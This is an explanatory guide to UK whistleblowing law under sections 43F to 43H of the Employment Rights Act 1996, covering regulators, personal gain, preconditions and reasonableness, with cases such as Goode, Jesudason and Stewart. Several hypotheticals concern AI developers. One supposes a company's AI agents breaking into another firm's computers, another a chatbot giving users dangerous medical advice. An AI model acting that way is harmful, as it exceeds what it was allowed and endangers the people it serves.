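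The HSE's entry may be the most promising for a danger from an AI model itself, because it includes risks to the public connected with "the activities of persons at work". Building a model is work, so an engineer who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can argue that her concern falls within those words. Her belief that it does only has to be reasonable. The employer would reply that the HSE deals mainly with workplaces and that a safety specialist ought to know it. The business secretary's entry is also loosely worded, since "misconduct" in relation to companies could cover much of what an AI developer might do wrong. Both arguments rest on the wording of the order, and a worker who relied on either would be taking a risk.

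The police have no general entry in the list of prescribed persons. The tribunal in *Korashi* considered the doctor's visit to the police station under sections 43G and 43H, as it would a disclosure to any other outsider. An employee who tells the police she thinks colleagues have broken into another company's computers would have to meet the third-tier conditions, even though the police might well seem the obvious people to call.

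An MP will often be the most convenient choice. The order lets a worker tell an MP about any subject on its list, as the government's 2014 guidance, BIS's *Blowing the whistle to a prescribed person*, confirmed. The worker does not have to work out which regulator is responsible, and the MP need not be their own. The technology secretary is usually an MP, so an engineer at a private company who cannot use the section on ministers may still be able to write to the secretary as an MP under section 43F.

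Telling an MP is no easier in other respects. If the engineer with the medical messages sent her letter to her MP, she would have the same problem with her second paragraph, because section 43F does not cover a failure that fits none of the listed subjects, even if the worker reports it to an MP. The worker would then have to rely on the rules for wider disclosures, where one of the preconditions is available only if nobody is prescribed for the failure.

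## What opens the way to the press under section 43G?

Section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* deals with disclosures to anyone the earlier sections leave out, such as a journalist, a campaign group or the police. The worker has to pass five tests:

1. The disclosure qualifies under section 43B.
2. The worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, are substantially true.
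3. The worker does not make the disclosure for personal gain.
4. At least one of the three preconditions in section 43G(2) exists.
5. It was reasonable, in all the circumstances, to make the disclosure.

A worker must pass every test in section 43G to be protected by it. On substantial truth, 3PB Barristers' *Protected disclosures how not to draft a list of issues* cites Judge Richardson's explanation in *Soh v Imperial College* that believing something is true, which section 43G requires, is different from believing only that the information tends to show it.

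### Fees, book deals and other gains

The bar on personal gain depends on why the worker made the disclosure. A worker who sells a story to a newspaper fails the test, as does one who bets against the employer's shares and then gives a reporter the bad news. If a worker asks for nothing and the newspaper later sends a cheque, the payment does not change the worker's original purpose. A tribunal would want to know whether anyone had mentioned money before the disclosure.

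A book deal makes it harder to show that a disclosure was not made for personal gain. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer talks to a reporter in March and a publisher offers her a contract in September. She can say that she had no book in mind in March. But the book is a further disclosure, even if it only repeats what the newspaper printed, because section 43L(3) treats bringing information to the attention of people who already know it as disclosing it. If the employer punishes her for the book, she will have to explain the publisher's advance. Giving the advance to charity would help, since the Act refers to "personal" gain.

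Many people would have mixed purposes, and the Act does not specify how to treat them. In *Street*, the Court of Appeal applied the old good faith test by looking at the worker's predominant motive, and a worker could argue for the same approach to personal gain. The employer could reply that Parliament wrote "solely or mainly" in section 43C and left those words out of section 43G.

Acting out of spite is not acting for personal gain. Brightmine's *Public interest disclosure* notes that the claimant in *Street* was motivated by personal antagonism but not by personal gain. It is less clear whether protecting one's reputation counts as gain. The Employment Appeal Tribunal treated Dr Bright's wish to protect her good name as a question of good faith. An employer might now try to call such a motive personal gain, though that would stretch the ordinary meaning of the words.

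### Does a foreign reward count as personal gain?

Under section 43L(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, tribunals must ignore "any reward payable by or under any enactment" when deciding whether a disclosure was made for personal gain. This exception matters less in Britain than it might seem. HM Revenue and Customs, for example, can pay informants under statute, but it is also a prescribed person for tax matters, so disclosures to it can fall under section 43F, which has no bar on personal gain.

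The exception matters more when a worker reports to an authority abroad. An American statute lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pay informants a share of the penalties it collects. The SEC is not on the British list of prescribed persons, so an employee in London who tells it that an AI company has misled investors has to rely on the third tier. If she hoped for a reward, her protection may depend on whether "enactment" includes American legislation.

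The wording of Part IVA suggests that "enactment" does not include foreign law. Where Parliament wanted to include foreign law, in section 43B(2), it referred expressly to the law of "any other country or territory". Section 43E was amended to state that "enactment" there includes Acts of the Scottish Parliament. If Scottish Acts had to be expressly included, it is hard to see how the word covers US law without similar wording.

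The employee could answer that a law protecting reports of wrongdoing abroad should not penalise her for using the reward scheme that applies to that wrongdoing. Courts do read these provisions with their purpose in mind. But according to *Whistleblowing Law and Practice* (Lewis, Bowers and colleagues, 2020), the Court of Appeal took that approach in *Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2017) and also said that purpose does not let a court distort the language of a statute. The employer probably has the better argument, although no appeal court appears to have decided the point.

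Even if the employer is right, the employee can argue that she did not report the problem for the money, which will be easier if she raised it before she knew about the reward. A reward for telling the authority also does not automatically remove protection from a separate disclosure to a journalist, unless she spoke to the journalist to push the authority towards a penalty and a payout.

### Fear of retaliation

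A worker who passes the test on personal gain must also meet one of the three preconditions. Precondition (a) is met if, when making the disclosure, the worker reasonably believes that the employer will subject them to a detriment for telling the employer or a prescribed person. The detriment could be dismissal, losing a promotion or being moved off a project.

The Act uses the word "will", so a general worry that speaking up might harm a career is unlikely to be enough. The harm also has to come from the employer. An AI researcher who only fears that other companies will refuse to hire her does not meet the precondition.

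The retaliation condition in section 43G refers to disclosure to the employer "or" to a prescribed person, such as a regulator. On an ordinary reading, a worker who expects retaliation for telling a manager does not also have to expect it for telling a regulator. But if she could safely have gone to a regulator, the employer will raise that when the tribunal considers whether going to the press was reasonable.

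The best evidence is often how the employer treated the last person who spoke up. *Stewart*, a single tribunal ruling, concerned a civil servant who talked to the BBC. A colleague had raised similar concerns internally and then resigned, and she inferred that he had been pressured to leave. According to Linklaters' *Blowing the whistle to the media*, the tribunal thought it reasonable for her to expect an unfavourable reception too. An unfavourable reception is not always a detriment, so another panel might want stronger evidence, such as threatening messages from a manager or a written warning to staff against raising a particular subject.

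The worker does not have to prove that the employer punished the colleague, because the precondition concerns what she could reasonably believe. Suppose an AI developer dismisses two researchers a week after they criticise its safety testing. A third researcher might reasonably believe that she would be dismissed for doing the same. Her belief would be harder to defend if she had seen convincing evidence that the two had stolen files.

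An employer with 50,000 staff and an anonymous hotline can fairly argue that the worker could have used the hotline without risk. The argument is weaker when only four engineers had access to the test results, because the employer could easily guess who had called.

### A likely cover-up with no regulator to tell

Precondition (b) is met when nobody is prescribed for the relevant failure and the worker reasonably believes that telling the employer is likely to lead to someone concealing or destroying the evidence. Both parts are necessary. If a regulator is responsible for the subject, a worker who fears a cover-up can go there without alerting the employer. If no regulator is responsible but the evidence is safe, she can tell the employer and see how it responds.

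Suppose an engineer finds logs showing that her company's AI agents have broken into another firm's computers. The police are not on the list, and suppose nobody who is on it covers the break-in. To call a newspaper under precondition (b), she also needs grounds for thinking the evidence is at risk. She has a good case if the manager responsible controls the only copy of the logs and has already deleted messages about the incident. Her case is much weaker if the security team keeps copies that the manager cannot alter.

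No appeal decision appears to have been decided on precondition (b), so its interpretation rests mainly on the wording. Section 43F allows for a reasonable mistake about which subjects a regulator covers, but the first part of precondition (b) requires that nobody is in fact prescribed for the failure. A worker who searches the list of prescribed persons carefully but misses an entry may therefore fail to meet the precondition, even if most people would have missed it too.

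This can reverse each side's argument about the list. If an engineer tells the Health and Safety Executive about a dangerous AI model, she will argue that the Executive's entry covers risks from models, and her employer will argue that it does not. If she tells a newspaper instead and relies on precondition (b), they will swap positions. MPs are prescribed only for subjects that the order lists for someone else, so they do not fill true gaps in the list.

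Ministers may also add a regulator to the list after the worker has spoken. In *Stolt Offshore Ltd v Miklaszewicz*, a worker told the Inland Revenue about his employer in 1993, before the whistleblowing rules or the list existed, and lost his job in 2000. The Court of Session held that the rules could still protect him, because the date of the dismissal mattered most. Lewis and colleagues argue that the date of the disclosure should decide whether it was protected, and that *Stolt* does not support removing protection afterwards. That seems right, because if the government made the AI Security Institute a prescribed person next year, it would be unfair to use the change against someone who had gone to the press this year because there was no prescribed person to tell.

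### An earlier complaint about the same thing

Precondition (c) is met if the worker has already disclosed "substantially the same information" to the employer or to a prescribed person under section 43F. It is usually the easiest to prove, because a dated email to a manager can be enough proof. The worker does not have to show that anyone would have retaliated or destroyed evidence.

The email has to say enough, though. A vague complaint was insufficient in Employment Cases Update's *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc UKEAT/0442/09/DM* (2010), an EAT decision. Mr Goode had worked for the retailer since 1983 and managed its customer relations database. On 30 July 2008 he learned that it proposed to cut its enhanced redundancy payments from 2.5 times the statutory formula to twice the formula, and to lower the cap from 70 weeks' salary to 52. He told his line manager, Mr Raichura, that the proposals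 were "disgusting" and asked for his view. Raichura suggested raising the matter with the Business Involvement Group, which represented staff.

Goode emailed the group's chairman that day to say that the company was trying to push the change through so that it could announce redundancies soon afterwards. He also emailed *The Times* to ask whether it would keep him anonymous. On 18 August he sent the newspaper a letter about the plans, with the company's proposal attached. Marks & Spencer identified him as the source and dismissed him on 3 September. He claimed automatic unfair dismissal and relied on the conversation with Raichura to satisfy precondition (c).

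The employment tribunal rejected the claim, and the EAT dismissed Goode's appeal. When Goode called the proposals disgusting, he told Raichura how he felt but gave him no information tending to show that the company was likely to break a legal obligation. The EAT was willing to assume that both men had the written proposal in mind, but this did not help Goode because the document only set out changes to a discretionary scheme and invited comments.

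That meant precondition (c) was not met. The EAT also held that the letter to *The Times* was not a qualifying disclosure, since nothing in it could reasonably be believed to show a likely breach. It was more critical of how the tribunal had dealt with reasonableness. Goode had given ample evidence of why he felt he had to go to the press, and the EAT said it would have been inclined to allow the appeal if reasonableness had been the only issue.

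Goode had put more of his complaint in his email to the staff group than in his remark to his manager, but he relied only on the remark. He believed that the redundancy terms had become part of employees' contracts, because in 25 years he had never known anyone receive less than the full amount. If he had written that to Raichura and explained why the proposal would break those contracts, he would have had a much stronger case for meeting precondition (c). He would still have needed to make the same argument in his letter to *The Times*. Today he would also have to show that he reasonably believed both disclosures were in the public interest.

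In *Goode*, the EAT relied on an earlier decision that separated "information" from allegations and opinions. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that an allegation can also contain information, and that its context matters. A worker whose complaint mixes facts with anger is therefore safer than *Goode* alone might suggest, though just calling something "disgusting" would probably still not be enough.

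### When the facts stay the same but the belief changes

Goode's lawyers reasonably argued that the earlier disclosure required by precondition (c) need not have qualified under section 43B. The precondition requires the worker to have already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer, but does not state that this disclosure must have qualified. The EAT answered that the press disclosure has to qualify, so an earlier disclosure of substantially the same information must have qualified too.

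That is convincing where the worker told the manager almost nothing, but less so where only the worker's belief changes. Suppose an engineer sends her manager failed safety test results as a routine update. A month later she learns that the company was legally required to report the failures and has not done so, and she sends the same results to a journalist. Her first email did not qualify, because she did not then believe that the results tended to show a relevant failure. But the information is identical, and that is all the Act seems to require.

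A similar problem could arise for someone who first raises a matter only as a personal grievance and later sees that it affects the public. Employment tribunals have to follow *Goode*, though they might distinguish it on facts like these. The engineer can avoid the argument by writing to her manager again before she contacts the journalist and saying which duty she thinks the company has broken.

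### Who must have heard it, and what may be added

The earlier complaint must also have reached the right person. A confidential chat like the one in *Douglas* may not be enough, but a report through an authorised hotline counts because section 43C(2) applies to the whole of Part IVA. If the worker went to a regulator or an MP, that disclosure must have met all the conditions of section 43F. An overstated letter that failed the substantial truth test would not count as an earlier complaint.

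A worker can tell a journalist what happened after the first complaint. Section 43G(4) allows the later disclosure to include "action taken or not taken by any person" as a result of the earlier one. An engineer who reported missing safety tests in March can therefore tell a newspaper in June that the company did nothing. If she adds that it also lied to investors about its revenue, that is new information, and she would need to have raised it internally as well or to rely on another precondition for it.

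Precondition (c) does not require a worker to have waited for a reply or used the employer's official procedure. The tribunal considers those matters when it decides whether going public was reasonable, and workers who have satisfied precondition (c) can still lose on that question. The tribunal in *Bright* accepted that the psychiatrist had already raised substantially the same matter with her employer, but held that going to the *Evening Standard* was unreasonable, partly because she had not waited for a meeting her managers had arranged to discuss it.

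## When do tribunals find it reasonable to go public?

Meeting a precondition was not enough for Dr Bright, because a worker who goes to a newspaper must also show that this was reasonable "in all the circumstances of the case". Section 43G(3) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* lists six matters that a tribunal must consider:

- who received the disclosure
- how serious the relevant failure is
- whether the failure is continuing or likely to occur in the future
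- whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else
- if the worker relies on an earlier disclosure, what the employer or prescribed person did about it, or might reasonably be expected to have done
- if that earlier disclosure was to the employer, whether the worker followed any procedure that the employer had authorised

The Act does not rank these factors or limit tribunals to them, and a worker can lose on some and still win overall. In the leading case, *Jesudason v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* [2020] EWCA Civ 73, Sir Patrick Elias confirmed in the Court of Appeal that a tribunal must consider all the circumstances. He also treated reasonableness as essentially a question of fact, so two tribunals could reach different answers on similar facts without either making an error of law.

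### What the factors mean in practice

Going public is easier to justify when the failure is serious or still happening. If a factory is about to ship contaminated food, a news report may stop people eating it. If the food went out five years ago and the factory has since replaced the faulty equipment, a report comes too late for those customers, and the worker will need some other reason for going to the press. A worker does not have to wait until someone is hurt, because the Act also covers failures that are likely to happen.

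Under the Act, the confidentiality factor concerns a duty "owed by the employer to any other person", such as a hospital's duty to its patients, or a company's duty to a business partner whose trade secrets it has promised to keep. In a preliminary ruling in *Stewart*, the case of the civil servant who spoke to the BBC, the Employment Tribunal (2023) paraphrased this as a duty of confidentiality "to the employer". Tribunals have to apply the Act's wording, and the difference matters because almost every worker owes the employer some duty of confidence. Under the paraphrase, this factor would therefore count against the worker in nearly every disclosure to a journalist.

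Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to show a reporter that a chatbot has given users dangerous medical advice. If she hands over their conversations with names attached, she probably breaches a duty of confidentiality that the company owes to those users. She can avoid most of the problem by removing anything that identifies them. Even if she doesn't, the breach is only one factor for the tribunal to weigh. A worker who reveals only the company's own secrets could still lose protection, because the tribunal considers "all the circumstances" and can ask why she gave a journalist 10,000 internal documents when three would have made her point.

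The last two factors apply only to a worker who relies on precondition (c), the earlier complaint. The tribunal has to consider what the employer or prescribed person did about it and what they might reasonably be expected to have done. The expected action matters most when the worker goes to the press before hearing back. The Act sets no waiting period. Someone who reports a gas leak can expect action within the hour, while someone who reports irregularities in five years of accounts should expect the investigation to take weeks.

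Sometimes an employer fixes a problem without telling the worker who reported it. The statute's wording seems to favour the employer, since it refers to action the employer "has taken", whether or not the worker knew. The worker can respond that a tribunal must judge reasonableness as things stood when she spoke, as Elias did in *Jesudason*. Her argument seems better, as long as she asked, before calling a reporter, what had happened.

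If a worker told her manager but ignored the company's whistleblowing policy, the tribunal must take that into account. This ought to matter less if the policy would have sent her complaint to the person she was accusing.

The last two factors don't apply to workers who rely on fear of retaliation or a cover-up, but a tribunal can consider the same points under "all the circumstances". Linklaters expects a tribunal to closely examine the conduct of anyone who went straight to the press despite an internal policy, and to ask whether the employer or a regulator was better placed to investigate.

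### The surgeon whose complaints were already under review

Mr Jesudason was a consultant paediatric surgeon at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr E Jesudason v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* (2018) gives the fullest account of his case. Between March 2009 and November 2012, he questioned the competence of colleagues in his department and alleged bullying and racism. The trust that ran the hospital later accepted that most of these early disclosures were protected.

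In January 2011 the trust asked the Royal College of Surgeons to review the department. In August the College reported that surgical care did not fall below the acceptable standard in the UK. But it found that in five of the 20 cases witnesses had identified, either the care was sub-optimal or clinical oversight seemed weak. It also criticised the department for being too quick to rebut allegations and made many recommendations. Jesudason was unhappy with the outcome.

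In July 2012 he obtained a High Court injunction to stop the trust from considering whether to end his contract. At the trial that December, it emerged in cross-examination that he had received documents through the litigation and given them to the press. He dropped the case, paid the trust £100,000 in costs and resigned.

The following September he wrote to Margaret Hodge, the MP who chaired the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, and copied the letter to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health regulator, and others. He contacted Channel 4 that month and again in October. In 2014 he went to the BBC, spoke to the British Medical Association and presented to a European association of paediatric societies.

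The CQC was a prescribed person, so the copy he sent there was protected. The disclosures to Channel 4, the BBC and the two professional bodies had to satisfy section 43G, and the employment tribunal held that none of them was reasonable. It found that they contained "little if anything new", and that the failures were unlikely to continue or recur because the trust was working through an action plan based on the College's report. The tribunal also considered that many of his allegations were aimed personally at other surgeons, whose reputations the trust was entitled to protect. A tribunal may take that concern into account as part of all the circumstances, although it is not on the statutory list.

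The tribunal's reasoning on seriousness is less convincing. It said that the failures had become less serious because the allegations were old and the College had reported on them. But poor care of a child is just as serious five years later, and the Act deals separately with whether a failure is likely to happen again. The point probably made no difference to the result, since the action plan counted against him anyway.

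On appeal, Jesudason argued that the College had not examined everything. He had alleged that two surgeons wrongly suggested that a colleague was suicidal, and that the trust hid their admissions from that colleague's employment tribunal. The College's panel had chosen not to re-examine the colleague's case in any depth. Jesudason argued that the tribunal could not say the trust had put the alleged cover-up right if nobody had investigated it.

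The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this argument largely because his lawyers had not made it at the right time. The hearing had lasted 21 days and involved about 2,500 pages of documents, but their written argument on reasonableness was two sentences long and did not mention the alleged cover-up. The EAT said that a tribunal could expect lawyers in a case that size to make each point explicitly where it was relevant. It added that the allegation was unfounded and would not have helped him.

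### The limits the Court of Appeal set

The Court of Appeal dismissed Jesudason's appeal, but its reasoning was more favourable to whistleblowers than the EAT's. Lewis and colleagues report that Elias agreed it was too late to raise the alleged cover-up, but did not accept that making an allegation must have been unreasonable if it was later found to be false. If the worker reasonably believed the allegation was substantially true, the tribunal has to assess reasonableness as of the time of the disclosure, not with hindsight.

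An engineer who tells a newspaper that her company skipped a safety test may therefore keep her protection even if the missing results turn up a month later. But the same approach stops a worker who goes to the press on a hunch from relying on documents that later prove her right. In the preliminary ruling in *Stewart*, the Employment Tribunal cited *Jesudason* on hindsight and held that evidence from after Stewart's disclosures was at best marginally relevant to whether her beliefs had been reasonable.

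Elias also described disclosure to outsiders such as the media as a last resort, for cases where telling the employer or a regulator would not be adequate or appropriate. Going elsewhere will often be unreasonable if the employer has dealt with the matter or could reasonably be expected to.

A worker does not always have to complain internally first. Elias accepted that section 43G does not expressly require it, and two of the three preconditions exist for workers who have told nobody. But a worker who has told nobody needs a good explanation of why telling the employer or a regulator would not have been adequate.

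Jesudason's disclosures also failed because of how much he had put in them. Many of his complaints were ones that the College had found unsubstantiated or the trust had acted on. He had also given false accounts of how he came to resign and of being offered a six-figure sum to keep quiet. As Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G in Jesudason* (2020) records, Elias held that one issue worth disclosing does not protect "a host of complaints" that the worker had no justification for taking to the media. He said that whistleblowers must take some responsibility for how they frame their concerns. (Simon Gorton, a barrister at those chambers, acted for the trust.)

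*Jackson* has a similar effect on the test of substantial truth, since a worker can lose protection for an otherwise accurate report by including a baseless accusation. The reasonableness test goes further, because a worker could reasonably believe every complaint on her list and still lose protection if her employer had already dealt with most of them.

Jesudason might have done better with a short, accurate disclosure about only the colleague's treatment, which would have been much easier to defend. Elias did not accept the trust's argument that the complaints about that treatment were of no real significance, and the College had largely not addressed them. Jesudason would still have had to explain why he took the matter to television.

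Elias's interpretation of section 43G binds employment tribunals and the EAT. His remarks about hindsight may not have been necessary to the decision, because Jesudason had already lost the point by raising it too late, but a tribunal is unlikely to ignore them.

### The civil servant who spoke to Newsnight

The best-known recent success under section 43G is *Stewart v Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, which an employment tribunal in London decided in February 2025. Josie Stewart had worked for Britain's foreign ministry (the FCDO) since 2015 and spent time at the embassy in Kabul. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, she volunteered for the crisis centre handling the evacuation and worked there for just over two weeks.

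A colleague, Raphael Marshall, had raised concerns internally about the evacuation and then resigned. He later told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the FCDO's handling of it was "chaotic". *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case* (Markson, 2025) reports that the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, called Marshall's evidence inaccurate. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, said it was "complete nonsense" that he had intervened to help an animal charity, Nowzad. Stewart also read media comments dismissing Marshall as one relatively junior official.

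On 7 December 2021 Stewart gave an anonymous interview to Sima Kotecha, a journalist on the BBC's *Newsnight*. According to Stewart's witness statement, Kotecha had told her that the government might dismiss Marshall's account unless someone corroborated it. Stewart said she could do so from her own work in the crisis centre.

The following month Kotecha was investigating whether the government had put animals ahead of people in the evacuation, and Stewart sent her screenshots of two emails marked "Official Sensitive". Both sides later agreed that the emails did not show a decision to do so. On 27 January 2022 Kotecha posted images of them on Twitter, with enough of Stewart's email address visible to identify her. The FCDO suspended her five days later and soon withdrew her security clearance. Her employment ended that September because, the department said, there was no job she could do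 without clearance.

### Why the tribunal thought the interview was reasonable

The FCDO argued that Stewart should have raised her concerns internally. But as Markson reported, the tribunal held that she had acted reasonably in going to the BBC, because Marshall had already made the relevant information or allegations public and ministers were publicly disputing them.

The surgeon in *Jesudason*, by contrast, lost partly because he was repeating old information. The cases seem to differ in whether the repetition added anything. The College had already examined most of Jesudason's complaints, so the public learned little when he aired them again. In Stewart's case, the public had one official's word against that of the prime minister and foreign secretary. As a second witness from inside the crisis centre, Stewart gave people a better reason to believe the first official, even if she revealed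 few new facts.

The denials also made complaining inside the department less realistic for her, since its own minister had publicly rejected much the same account. The tribunal accepted that she could reasonably expect an unfavourable reception, given what she thought had happened to Marshall. It also heard that she had experienced "a culture in FCDO which silences concerns".

The best argument against Stewart was probably her refusal to take part in the department's "lessons learned" exercise. Hall reported in *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO* that she declined because she thought the response to the crisis had been "unforgivably bad" and expected a "whitewash". Dr Bright lost on reasonableness partly because she did not wait for a meeting that her managers had arranged, and a different panel might have held Stewart's refusal against her in the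 same way.

*Stewart* less clearly helps a worker who gives documents to a journalist. Linklaters describes the interview as the qualifying disclosure, and the press reports do not explain what the tribunal decided about the emails. Disclosing the emails would have been harder to defend, because the FCDO had marked them as sensitive and they did not show what the journalist was trying to establish. The second reason would not be decisive, because the tribunal would have to consider how the emails reasonably appeared to Stewart when she sent them.

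### When the employer's denial is made to Parliament

Stewart's argument depended on showing that people in authority were giving the public a false picture, and some of them had said the same to parliamentary committees. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents courts and tribunals from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings. The FCDO therefore asked the tribunal to remove parts of her witness statement before the main hearing.

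In one passage, Stewart referred to Raab's evidence that the crisis centre's efforts had matched what was required. In another, she criticised the national security adviser for telling a committee that the evacuation was a "qualified success". Her barrister said she was only explaining what she had believed and was not asking for a ruling on who was right. Employment Judge Spencer thought this was still "questioning" the evidence, and ordered five passages removed from the statement in whole or in part.

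Stewart could still rely on what ministers had said outside Parliament and explain from her own experience why she thought it was misleading, so the core of her case was unaffected. The judge also rejected her argument that the whistleblowing provisions override Article 9.

The ruling does not bind other tribunals, but the Bill of Rights applies to all of them, and the judge relied on decisions of higher courts. The same problem could easily arise at an AI developer. If a chief executive tells a select committee that the company tests every model before release, an engineer who knows otherwise may go to a newspaper to correct the record. She could then have trouble telling a tribunal that the chief executive's evidence was false. If the company has made the same claim in a press release, she would be wise to base her explanation on that.

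### Which of Stewart's claims succeeded

Although the tribunal found that Stewart had made a protected disclosure, it dismissed her claim for detriment over her suspension. It called the suspension "unavoidable" because she needed security clearance for her job and the department was reviewing it. The tribunal upheld her claim for detriment over the withdrawal of her clearance.

She lost her claim for automatic unfair dismissal, which requires the protected disclosure to be the main reason for the dismissal, but won her claim for ordinary unfair dismissal. The department had never considered her argument that she was a whistleblower, and the tribunal held that no reasonable employer could have dismissed her through a process that "failed to engage in any way" with her case.

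The FCDO argued that whistleblowing rights do not entitle people with a record of leaking to security clearance (Cooke, 2025, *Whistleblower who exposed chaos of Afghanistan evacuation wins unfair dismissal case*). Stewart's barrister replied that this argument would "drive a coach and horses through" the 1998 Act. Stewart's success on the clearance claim shows that the department could not avoid liability just because the decision concerned security.

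The tribunal left compensation and other remedies to a later hearing. No remedy award or appeal had been reported by early December 2026. James and West's *FCDO whistleblower wins case against government* reports that Stewart's solicitors called the ruling the first to hold that a civil servant can lawfully give unauthorised information directly to the media. The ruling may well encourage others, but it does not bind other tribunals.

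### The two cases factor by factor

The table compares what the tribunals found, or what the facts suggest where no finding has been reported.

| Factor | *Jesudason* | *Stewart* |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Channel 4, the BBC and two professional bodies | The BBC |
| Seriousness | Poor surgical care, bullying and racism, which the tribunal thought had become less serious | Danger to Afghans who had helped Nato, with lives "potentially at stake" |
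| Continuing or likely to recur | Unlikely, because the trust was carrying out an action plan | The crisis of August 2021 had passed, but ministers were still disputing the allegations |
| Confidence the employer owes to others | No separate finding reported | No separate finding reported |
| Action on an earlier disclosure | An outside review, followed by the action plan | Did not apply directly, as she had not complained internally; she believed Marshall had been pressured to leave after he did |
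| Employer's procedure | No separate finding reported; his lawyers stressed that he told the trust first | Did not apply directly; she had declined to join the "lessons learned" exercise |
| Other circumstances | Little new information, some false statements and personal attacks on colleagues | Support from a second witness for a disputed public account |
| Reasonable? | No | Yes |

Jesudason did more than Stewart to raise his concerns through official channels. He complained to his employer for more than three years and, as his lawyers pointed out, went to regulators before the media. Stewart went to a journalist without making the same disclosure internally. A worker therefore cannot assume that going to the press is reasonable just because they have completed the earlier steps. Going public may become harder to justify if those steps produce a serious response, as they did at Alder Hey.

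Jesudason could also point to letters that the trust's chairman sent to MPs and others from October 2013. They said independent investigations had found the allegations "completely without foundation", which the tribunal said overstated the case. Three of Jesudason's five section 43G disclosures came after those letters began. He still lost, probably because the College had investigated and the trust was acting on its recommendations. If the trust had ignored the College's report, the chairman's letters would have given Jesudason a much better reason to go to the BBC.

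The BBC was a recipient in both cases. Choosing a respected broadcaster helped Stewart, but it was not enough to protect disclosures that were unreasonable for other reasons.

### Does it matter which outlet the worker chooses?

The first factor in section 43G(3) is the recipient's identity, but the Act does not rank outside recipients. Linklaters considers the media almost always the least suitable, because an employer or regulator is usually better placed to investigate. The EAT took a similar view in *Korashi*. A worker who goes to the press should therefore be able to explain what publicity could achieve that a report to someone with power to act could not. Stewart had a good explanation, because part of her complaint was that the government was misleading the public.

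Disclosure to a **public broadcaster** may be the easiest kind of media disclosure to defend. The *Stewart* tribunal mentioned the BBC's status as the UK's public service broadcaster. British broadcasters also have to follow rules on accuracy and impartiality, so a worker can say she expected journalists to check her account and ask the employer for a response. The tribunal considered only the BBC, so its ruling does not show that going to a commercial channel or a foreign broadcaster would have been unreasonable.

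A **newspaper** can also be a reasonable choice, as the EAT's sympathy for Goode's decision to write to *The Times* suggests. A worker can strengthen her case by choosing a reporter who knows the subject and will check technical claims. If a problem mainly affects one industry, the trade press may reach the people who can fix it and do less damage to the employer. Choosing a publication that she knew would exaggerate the story or print customers' private details would be harder to defend.

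Whether it is reasonable to tell a **campaign group** is likely to depend on what the group can do. A patient safety charity may understand a hospital's failings better than a general reporter would, and may get a regulator's attention without publishing anything. An employer will have a stronger objection if the group is campaigning to shut the company down and is likely to publish whatever it receives. A worker may be best protected by speaking to the group's solicitor first, because section 43D covers what she says while obtaining legal advice.

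Telling a specialist audience did not help Jesudason. Doctors at a British Medical Association meeting could understand complaints about surgery, but he was repeating allegations that the College had examined or that were false.

A **social media post** will usually be the hardest to justify. No editor checks it or asks the employer for its side, so the worker is responsible for every word, and Elias's warning about how whistleblowers frame their concerns applies fully. The post may also reach people who could misuse the information. An engineer who finds a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon would struggle to defend posting the method online, even if it was reasonable to tell the public that the company had ignored the problem.

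Posting publicly may be easier to defend when people need a warning immediately. If a health app is telling users to take dangerous doses and the company is not answering its phones, a public post might reach them before a newspaper could. The post should tell users what they need to know to stay safe, and it can leave out the worker's opinions of the chief executive.

Copying a regulator into a message does not protect its disclosure to the other recipients. Jesudason argued that because his letter was protected when it went to the CQC, it was also protected when it went to others. The Court of Appeal rejected this because it would let a worker avoid the conditions for telling outsiders by copying in a regulator. Old Square Chambers notes that the same applied to people who received the letter by forwarded email. So a worker who tags a regulator in a public post still has to show that it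 was reasonable to tell the public.

Similarly, a worker who talks to a journalist in confidence has made a narrower disclosure than one who publishes the same material herself. But a tribunal can still consider what she expected the journalist to do with it, and she may not be able to control what happens next. Stewart, for example, asked for anonymity but lost it because of a reporter's tweet. Anyone sending screenshots to a journalist should first remove names, email addresses and other details that could identify the sender.

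## When is a failure serious enough to skip the earlier steps under section 43H?

Suppose a technician finds one night that a dam above a town is cracking. His manager would act at once but isn't answering the phone, so the technician calls the local radio station. He has not told his employer or a regulator, and he has no reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, so he meets none of the preconditions in section 43G, even if his call was sensible.

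Section 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* could protect a worker. It replaces the preconditions with a requirement that the relevant failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not disclose it for personal gain, and must act reasonably in disclosing it.

### What still counts when a tribunal considers reasonableness

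The identity of the recipient is the only one of the six matters a tribunal must consider under section 43G that is also named in section 43H. The civil servant in *Stewart* relied on both sections, and the Employment Tribunal noted in its preliminary ruling that breach of confidentiality is a factor listed in section 43G but not in section 43H.

The shorter list is of limited help to the worker because the tribunal must still consider all the circumstances. An employer can argue that the worker gave away patients' names, ignored a hotline or could have rung a regulator. It can also quote Sir Patrick Elias's remark in *Jesudason* that telling outsiders should be a last resort. He was interpreting section 43G, but Lewis and colleagues report that he based the remark on the structure of the legislation, which includes section 43H.

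The worker can reply that Parliament left earlier complaints and internal procedures off the list in section 43H. If failing to use a hotline were enough to defeat a claim, the tribunal would in effect be restoring the preconditions. This argument seems right for the technician at the dam, who had no time to spare, but less persuasive for someone who spent three weeks choosing a newspaper.

Even when nobody disputes how serious the failure is, the choice of recipient can determine whether the disclosure is protected. If a factory worker learns that a batch of heart medicine contains poison, she can easily justify warning the hospitals that have it, because they can stop using it the same day. Telling a weekly gossip magazine would be much harder to justify, because the warning might not be published for days.

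### Who decides whether the failure is exceptionally serious?

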